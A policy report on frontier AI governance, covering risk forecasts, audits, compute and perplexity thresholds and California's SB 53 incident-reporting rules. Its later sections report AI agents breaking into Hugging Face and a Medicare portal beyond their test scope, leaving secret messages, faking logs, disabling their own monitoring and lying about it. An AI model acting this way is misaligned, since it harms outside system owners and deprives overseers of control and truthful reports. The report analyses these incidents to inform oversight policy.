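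Neither survey estimated how much risk would remain. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts conducted in late 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For dangerous capabilities, which include skill at deception and weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5% if governments and organisations carried on as before and 12% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Between the same two scenarios, the estimate fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and from 17% to 9% for misalignment.

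On these figures, moderate policies would remove somewhat less than half of the gravest risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks. But they deliberately left the "efforts" undefined, so one expert may have imagined a voluntary code and another a licensing system. Officials therefore can't use the study to decide which measure to adopt.

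In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported conditional forecasts from 46 experts in biosecurity and biology. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if frontier models also had closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the two safeguards together would remove nearly nine-tenths of the added risk.

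A break-even calculation needs a number like this, but this one depends on conditions that governments may not be able to meet, since Chinese developers already publish the weights of strong models. The experts also underestimated AI progress. Most thought AI would not match a leading team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

### What policymakers look for

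Officials and legislators have to consider questions that these studies left out, such as whether they already have the authority for a measure, what it will cost companies, who will vote for it, whether it helps their country against rivals, and who will be blamed if something goes wrong.

Concern for national advantage can lead people to support a safety institution as well as oppose it. Mahmood (2026) wrote *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. He praises the administration for repealing "burdensome" regulations, yet he wants Congress to increase CAISI's funding and give it the statutory basis it lacks. He argues that the government needs to assess foreign models, foresee bottlenecks such as energy shortages, and remove rules that would hold American companies back. Safety researchers can welcome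 the money, but an agency that Congress funds to help America compete may later hesitate to publish a result that slows an American company down.

Existing authority matters because new powers take time and votes. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that after the break-ins by OpenAI's agents became public in July 2026, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked the company for a briefing, at the request of Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat. A group of Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. These steps needed no new law and cost other companies nothing. They also showed voters that officials were trying to establish who was responsible.

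Many observers think it will take a larger accident to change policy. In Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, more than 70% of the foreign policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations called a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for such a change. Only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep pace with AI. If the majority is right, governments will pass the measures that best fit the latest accident, which may not be the ones experts rate most highly.

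Political feasibility can also change fast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and 25% by 2028. The survey closed on June 10, 2026, two days before the export controls on Anthropic's models. The institute did not count the controls as a restriction on first release, because the models had already been released, but the controls were close to what most of the experts had thought was years away.

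### What voters want

Polls suggest that American voters would accept much stronger rules than Congress has passed. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and the same share wanted companies to disclose their safety test results. Eighty per cent supported letting the federal government block a risky system.

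Pollsters can inflate such figures by asking about a rule without offering an alternative. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, about 1,000 likely voters had to choose between policies. They preferred required safeguards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the only options were a temporary ban and no rules, they preferred the ban. The institute favours AI oversight, but its result is hard to explain just by people's reluctance to say no to pollsters.

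The support may still be shallow. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that people in North America and Europe have less trust in their own governments to regulate AI than people in Southeast Asia. A senator can reasonably conclude from these polls that voters want rules, and still not fear that they will punish anyone for failing to write them.

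### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, the day of the US order on voluntary testing, proposes a federal law modelled on state legislation in California, New York and Illinois. Large developers would have to assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks, secure unreleased model weights, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers and pay for an independent audit every year. The most capable models would also need a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI had the staff and equipment.

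CAISI could recommend changes after an evaluation but could not block the release. It would have to finish by a deadline set in law, and if it ran late for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks.

These terms suit OpenAI, which would keep the final decision on release, know the longest possible delay and follow one set of rules instead of fifty. OpenAI asks Congress to fund CAISI properly, but if Congress didn't, the public would lose the evaluation without any loss to the company. The reporting duty covers incidents "involving deployed models". Read literally, this might have excused OpenAI from reporting its agents' break-ins, because they began in internal testing.

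In Verasight's poll, 43% said the industry's proposed regulations were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they mainly protected the public. But proposals can serve the companies' interests and still be good policy. A deadline would protect every developer from an indefinite wait, including small ones that could run out of money. And now that OpenAI has publicly accepted compulsory evaluation and audits, its competitors will find it harder to tell Congress that these are unworkable.

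### Mandatory audits under the five tests

Third-party audits are popular with experts, voters and OpenAI, but these groups do not all mean the same thing by them. The experts in the 2024 survey rated audits of a model before its release, by auditors who could modify it for testing. Illinois instead requires audits of companies. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6 obliges large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, starting on January 1, 2028. The high scores for model audits are only weak evidence for these company audits.

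Whether audits are technically feasible depends on how much certainty the government wants. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more access to confidential information and an examination of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues consider it a realistic near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They say the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, an admission made more credible because several of them work for organisations that test or audit AI.

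The institutional test is harder to pass because auditors need expertise in AI, security and company governance, as well as independence from the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme, a body to supervise the auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, but little of this exists. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, national security practitioners complained that the government has "no independent capacity for evaluation", so it could not easily check an auditor's work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* lists verification and compliance among the weaker parts of AI governance. However, the law would cover only a few large developers, so a dozen competent audit teams might be enough. Illinois has allowed about eighteen months to form them.

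Audits pass the legal test in Illinois, where the legislature has required them. No federal law does so, and one could still displace the Illinois requirement. The results of the political test also differ between Illinois and Washington. Varona (2026) reports in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* that the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously. Dougherty (2026) reports in Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois together make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, and hope similar laws in the three states will amount to a national standard. A federal audit mandate would have to get past a president who says he wants to leave AI where it is.

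Adequacy is the weakest point. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the Illinois auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. A company that promises little can therefore pass easily. The audit would be useful against a developer that quietly drops a promised test, especially since JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) notes that the results must be public. It would be much less useful against a new model with an unexpected ability. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, but the Illinois audit happens only once a year. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions it costs to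 develop a leading model.

The specialists who favor audits know about these weaknesses. In a preliminary survey for the 2024 study, one participant wrote that model audits are powerful only if someone has defined acceptable risk and models that fail stay off the market. A government could meet those conditions by setting an outside standard, having models audited before release and taking the power to block them. Experts are most confident in this kind of audit, but it is also the kind officials have most reason to doubt they can deliver, because each of these changes would cost companies more, require more authority from the legislature and make officials answerable for wrong decisions.

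## Deciding which developers and models to cover

A government that has settled on a measure, such as audits, still has to decide who must comply. Legislators choose a trigger, which is a measurable fact that brings a model or its developer under the rule. A statute that just covered "dangerous models" would leave companies unsure whether it applied to them, because often nobody knows how dangerous a model is until someone has tested it. The main candidates for a trigger are the amount of computation used in training, the model's measured abilities, and the developer's size or spending.

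### The triggers in force and proposed

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

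New York began with a different test of size. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that the original bill covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computation for such training. An amendment replaced spending with revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same two figures as California's law. This is convenient for companies that operate in both states, but a start-up that spent $400 million on training and had almost no revenue would have been a large developer under the old bill and isn't one now.

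The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. It presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. California's law doesn't allow such case-by-case decisions. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

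The US order on voluntary testing covers models based on their hacking ability rather than a compute threshold. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text of Executive Order 14409, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of this ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

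| Rule | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same two tests | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 operations; the Commission can designate other models | In force |
| Executive Order 14409 | Threshold on a classified hacking benchmark | Voluntary |
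| Federal bill drafted by Anthropic | More than 10^25 operations | Circulating in Congress |
| California, SB 27 | More than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research, and at least one model above 10^25 operations | Introduced in December 2026 |

The New York date comes from Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### Estimating a model's compute

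A developer can estimate the compute for the main training run before it starts, using a standard approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of one. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, so the calculation includes only these active parameters.

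Suppose a model has 500 billion active parameters (5 × 10^11) and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens (3 × 10^13). The run takes

6 × 5 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations,

which is just under the line in California and New York. With 40 trillion tokens the answer is 1.2 × 10^26, just over it. The second model would probably be a little better than the first, but nothing makes it dangerous at that particular point. The first model could also cross the line later, if reinforcement learning added slightly more than a ninth of the original compute.

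The California law directs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two criteria well but is harder to verify, because the leading companies usually keep their figures secret. On November 30, David Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic published figures suggesting that this estimate is far too high for most of its models.

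### What Anthropic's figures do to the thresholds

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so these models are below California's threshold.

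In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest lines, may still have used more. The law may therefore cover the best Claude models but miss many that would have led the field a few months earlier.

The omission affects even a company that is clearly a large frontier developer. Most of California's duties apply to the company's frontier models, and the law only encourages it to report critical incidents involving its other models. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold.

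People who defend compute thresholds say that compute is an easy first filter, meant to identify the models worth a closer look rather than to measure danger, and that evaluations can then assess those models. This is a good defence of a low threshold. Catching a harmless model means that its developer loses some time on tests and paperwork, but a dangerous model that the filter misses may never get a second look. A filter should therefore err towards catching too many models, and on McCandlish's figures a threshold of 10^26 errs towards catching too few.

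Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to cover more Claude models, and thinks it may affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. Companies don't often ask for rules that would restrict them more than their rivals, so this counts in favour of the proposal, though Anthropic already publishes much of what such rules require.

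Sacks objects that the lower threshold would cover the wrong companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October he warned that Anthropic's draft federal bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He later said that 10^25 was about a hundred times below the frontier. McCandlish's disclosure undermines this second point, since a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is less than ten times above the proposed threshold. The first point is stronger, because a model with 50 billion active parameters, a tenth as many as in the example above, would cross 10^25 operations if trained on about 34 trillion tokens, and more companies will be able to afford this as chips become cheaper.

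A test of the developer's size would answer most of that objection. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 27 would apply to a company that had spent more than $1 billion in twelve months on frontier AI research, including staff costs, and had trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. Few start-ups could meet the first condition. The compute test would then only need to exclude companies that spend heavily on research but don't train large models. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.

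The drawback is that a small company with an unusually good method could build a dangerous model and not be covered by the law. This becomes more likely as training gets more efficient. If better methods halved the necessary compute every year, a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations today would take 7.5 × 10^24 in four years, which is below even the EU's threshold. McCandlish expects progress to speed up, perhaps without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. He wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of single training runs.

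### Using measured ability as the trigger

An ability test would avoid these problems if it worked well, because it measures something much closer to the danger. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether it is covered, and under Executive Order 14409 the developer chooses whether to submit it for testing. A company that is worried about the result or in a hurry can decline.

Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold. It also prevents companies from working out in advance whether they will be covered, which would be a serious defect in a compulsory law. The order's threshold is based only on hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not qualify. Since some models can distinguish tests from real use, a low score is weaker evidence of a model's ability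 than a high one.

It would be better to use both kinds of trigger, with a low compute or spending threshold to determine which developers must submit models for testing and the test results to determine whether they have further duties. A developer would know in advance that it had to submit a model, and a small company with a harmless model would have little more to do after the tests. The government would also need a power like the Commission's to designate models that fall below the threshold, because otherwise nobody would have to test an efficient model from a small company.

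### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed measuring progress by perplexity instead. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use it to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

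log-perplexity = the average of −log *p* over all the tokens.

A lower number means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

Pachocki gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that OpenAI's figure had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

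One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it reflects better algorithms. If a company learns to train an equally good model with half the operations, its compute falls but its perplexity stays about the same. A commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) made this point and added that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

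Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A legislature could use the same measure to decide which models to cover. The main objection to both uses comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, and takes no account of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures behind the objection:

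| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A threshold of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, the more capable model. The same problem appears on a smaller scale among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical perplexity but scored 130, 133 and 140.

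Kaplan also thinks that companies could change a model's perplexity score by changing the training mix or the format of the test. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, yet could be extremely capable. They expect subtler tricks in practice and want technical auditors to look for them. Kaplan fears that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers potentially more dangerous. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warns that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

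Larsen and his co-authors still support a limit as one part of a wider system with a reasonable outside adjudicator. For now, each company measures perplexity with its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers. Larsen and his co-authors think a third party could fairly easily make the numbers comparable with a shared set of test data.

Perplexity would be most useful as a legal trigger alongside compute. If a law covered any model that met either test, a company would gain nothing by deliberately worsening its model's perplexity score while the training run still exceeded the compute threshold. The law could also cover an efficient model that fell below the compute threshold but had low perplexity. A model that gained its abilities from reinforcement learning that used little compute could still meet neither test, so measuring abilities directly would still be necessary.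 Kaplan himself prefers a combination that includes general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that takes effect at release does not cover a model that its developer never releases. Axios reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be safely released, and some staff are discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model then on sale.

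California and New York anticipated part of this problem by defining a frontier model by its training, so an unreleased model can qualify. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets a developer set another reasonable schedule, while New York requires the regulator's agreement. The summaries are confidential, and developers don't have to publish a report on a new model until they offer the model to outsiders. At the current pace, three months is also long enough for a company to train one model in September and another in November, and use both to write its code, before its next summary is due.

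The federal arrangement is weaker. Developers may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, but the order provides for government access for up to 30 days before a planned release to other trusted partners. If a company plans no release, that period never begins. The EU's rules mainly apply to developers that place a model on the European market, so they are poorly suited to a model used only inside an American company.

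Governments could have a developer's duties begin when it first uses a model extensively for its own work. Officials would have to define "extensively", and they would learn commercial secrets long before any product appeared. The case for this is still strong, because the break-ins of summer 2026 showed that a model can harm outsiders before its developer has released it.

### Open-weight and foreign models

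A law can regulate a developer that publishes its model's weights if the company is within its jurisdiction, but covering the people who download the model is much harder. California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A person who spends a few thousand dollars stripping the safeguards from a downloaded model uses a tiny fraction of that computing power, and so isn't a frontier developer even if the resulting model is dangerous. Requiring everyone who modifies a model to register would be impractical and would mostly burden harmless users.

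Foreign developers can also fall outside the rules. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the company's 2025 revenue as $105 million, about a fifth of the $500 million threshold for large developers in California and New York. Revenue had doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, it would first exceed the threshold in 2028, and the heavier duties on large developers would begin in 2029.

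Outsiders can't easily establish whether GLM-5.2 is a frontier model under these laws. The usual formula for estimating training compute requires both the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Anyone can count the parameters in the published weights, but NVIDIA's model card lists the amount of training data as undisclosed. New York's law applies to models operating even partly in the state, which could include a copy on a server in Manhattan, but New York officials would have few ways to compel a company in Beijing to answer their questions.

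### What CAISI could still do about GLM-5.2

CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's cooperation. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. Before relying on its own results, it reproduced some of the developer's published ones to make sure it had set the model up properly.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months old. One test measured how far each model could get towards a working attack on 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.2 completed 21% of the possible steps, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% for a preview of Mythos. CAISI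 also found that Z.ai had overstated the model's coding ability. Z.ai had placed it between two later Claude models, but it did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a private software test that could not have leaked into the training data.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used published jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing an attack without an openly malicious purpose, and it answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did. CAISI didn't test a copy with the safeguards removed, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

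An assessment like this is useful mainly to defenders. If open-weight models are about four months behind closed American ones in hacking, officials who see a worrying ability in a closed model have roughly that long before anyone can download something similar. They can use the time to find and repair vulnerable software, which is the purpose of the clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury to set up with industry. The estimate is rough, since it rests on one release and the lag could shrink. Assessments also need to come out quickly, and when NIST published this one on July 17, attackers had already been able to download and use the model for a month.

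## Obtaining information from developers

Even a law that covers the right companies can leave officials unaware of what those companies are doing. Developers know far more than anyone else about their models, especially before release, and they decide how much to share unless the law requires them to disclose information.

### What governments need to know

Officials need to find out what a model can do, above all in areas like hacking and biology, and how well its safeguards withstand attempts to get round them. They also need to hear about incidents, including those that hurt nobody, and about how companies use models they haven't released. And they need some idea of how fast the models are improving, because this determines how much time they have to prepare.

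Companies can safely publish some of this information, such as their safety frameworks. But publishing details of a new hacking ability before anyone has fixed the vulnerable software would help attackers. CSET suggests that a body such as CAISI could receive sensitive reports and pass them to agencies able to act on them. It also warns that too much secrecy would stop civil society from responding and could cause mistrust abroad.

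Developers write their own frameworks and reports, so governments need other sources as well. Employees may know about problems that a company left out of its reports, and outside assessors can check the company's evidence.

### What California requires

The main American example is California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. It applies to developers above a compute threshold and imposes heavier duties on large ones.

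| What the developer must provide | Who must provide it | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Review at least yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | The public | By the time they offer the model to outsiders |
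| Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| Notice of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Notice of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

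The framework must explain, among other things, how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased model weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risk that a model will evade oversight inside the company. The company sets its own thresholds and safeguards, but the law then requires it to follow them. The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

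Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under the clause if it doesn't.

A great deal depends on what counts as an incident. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single event. The event must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control. A "critical safety incident" is then one of four things:

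1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

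The first item is narrow. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's best model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this item unless someone was hurt.

### The first year of "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's law as a way to avoid acting too early or too late. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies verify the companies' claims. The evidence then helps legislators write better rules.

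Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented, since models have exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. They call the law a critical first step, but conclude that California still needs to find better ways to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. These are large gaps, because the law's main purpose is to produce evidence. In their view, choices about how much detail frameworks must include and how officials sort incident reports will also shape the law for years.

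Officials can easily check whether a company has published a framework that covers the required topics, and they can compare it with the company's other public statements. Checking whether a risk assessment is correct is much harder. SB 53 does not give any state body the right to test a model, search a company's logs or question its staff, and it does not give the Office of Emergency Services a general power to write more detailed reporting rules. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits, but the final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

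There has been little visible enforcement. At a hearing on August 10, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, but Mission Local's September account mentions no penalty. On November 18, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), which suggests the state no longer considers disclosure sufficient.

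### Why the Hugging Face hack was not reportable

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first serious test of SB 53. KQED reported that Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible. But an official from the Office of Emergency Services said at the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law.

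Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already explained, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, why the incident might not have to be reported. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, and nobody was hurt. The fourth requires deception, and in July the public evidence did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. It also excludes behavior that a test was designed to provoke. That condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities but had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. The last condition, which concerns an event with 50 victims, was the hardest to meet, because the agents had caused only limited financial damage and no injuries.

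The evidence of deception became stronger in late August, after the state official had given his answer. METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Even then, the law may not have required a report, because its condition about catastrophic risk is demanding. The law also puts the steps in the wrong order, because a company must decide whether its model deceived it, and what that implies about catastrophic risk, before it has to file a report that could help to settle those questions. Arnold and Llerena would instead require companies to report events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or that expose failures of safety and security.

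Even a compulsory report would have given California little information. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. Officials would also want to know how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice the incident and whether there had been earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena argue that agencies need investigative powers to get these answers because they can't predict every relevant question before a serious event.

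The outside inquiry did not fill this gap, because OpenAI limited its scope. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood could study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but only a body with legal powers is likely to establish what OpenAI's managers knew and when.

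### The Medicare breach and OpenAI's published cases

In June another OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

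SB 53 would have required notice within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger, but only if the breach was a critical safety incident. An event with minor effects doesn't meet the parts of that definition that require harm, so the breach could have qualified only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition, as Arnold and Llerena point out, so their laws would not have helped.

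If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have reported it to an office in California. That office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't provide for warning a foreign government or the victim. EU law requires serious incidents to be reported to European authorities. Data-breach laws generally require notification from the organisation whose records were exposed, which can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed. So quite possibly no existing rule on AI incidents obliged OpenAI to tell Australia anything.

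A simpler duty would have covered both break-ins. Legislators could require a developer whose agent enters an outside system without permission to tell the system's owner within perhaps three days of finding out. Nobody would have to decide whether the agent was deceptive or whether the event foreshadowed a catastrophe.

OpenAI had voluntarily published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). The cases are useful to anyone trying to prevent such behaviour, but the company chose which to publish, when, and in how much detail, so outsiders can't tell whether the 19 are nearly all of the cases or a small fraction. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. That gives some reason to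 doubt that the published list is complete.

On October 20 OpenAI described two further cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI said the behaviour might be benign persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. These cases come much closer to California's definition of deception than the Medicare breach does. But under SB 53, whether the state hears about such behaviour depends on whether the company judges that it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which is hard to judge when the company can't explain the behaviour.

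### METR's assessment of Anthropic

SB 53 does not specifically require companies to report how fast their models are improving. The best public evidence on this comes from outside assessors whom Anthropic invited in.

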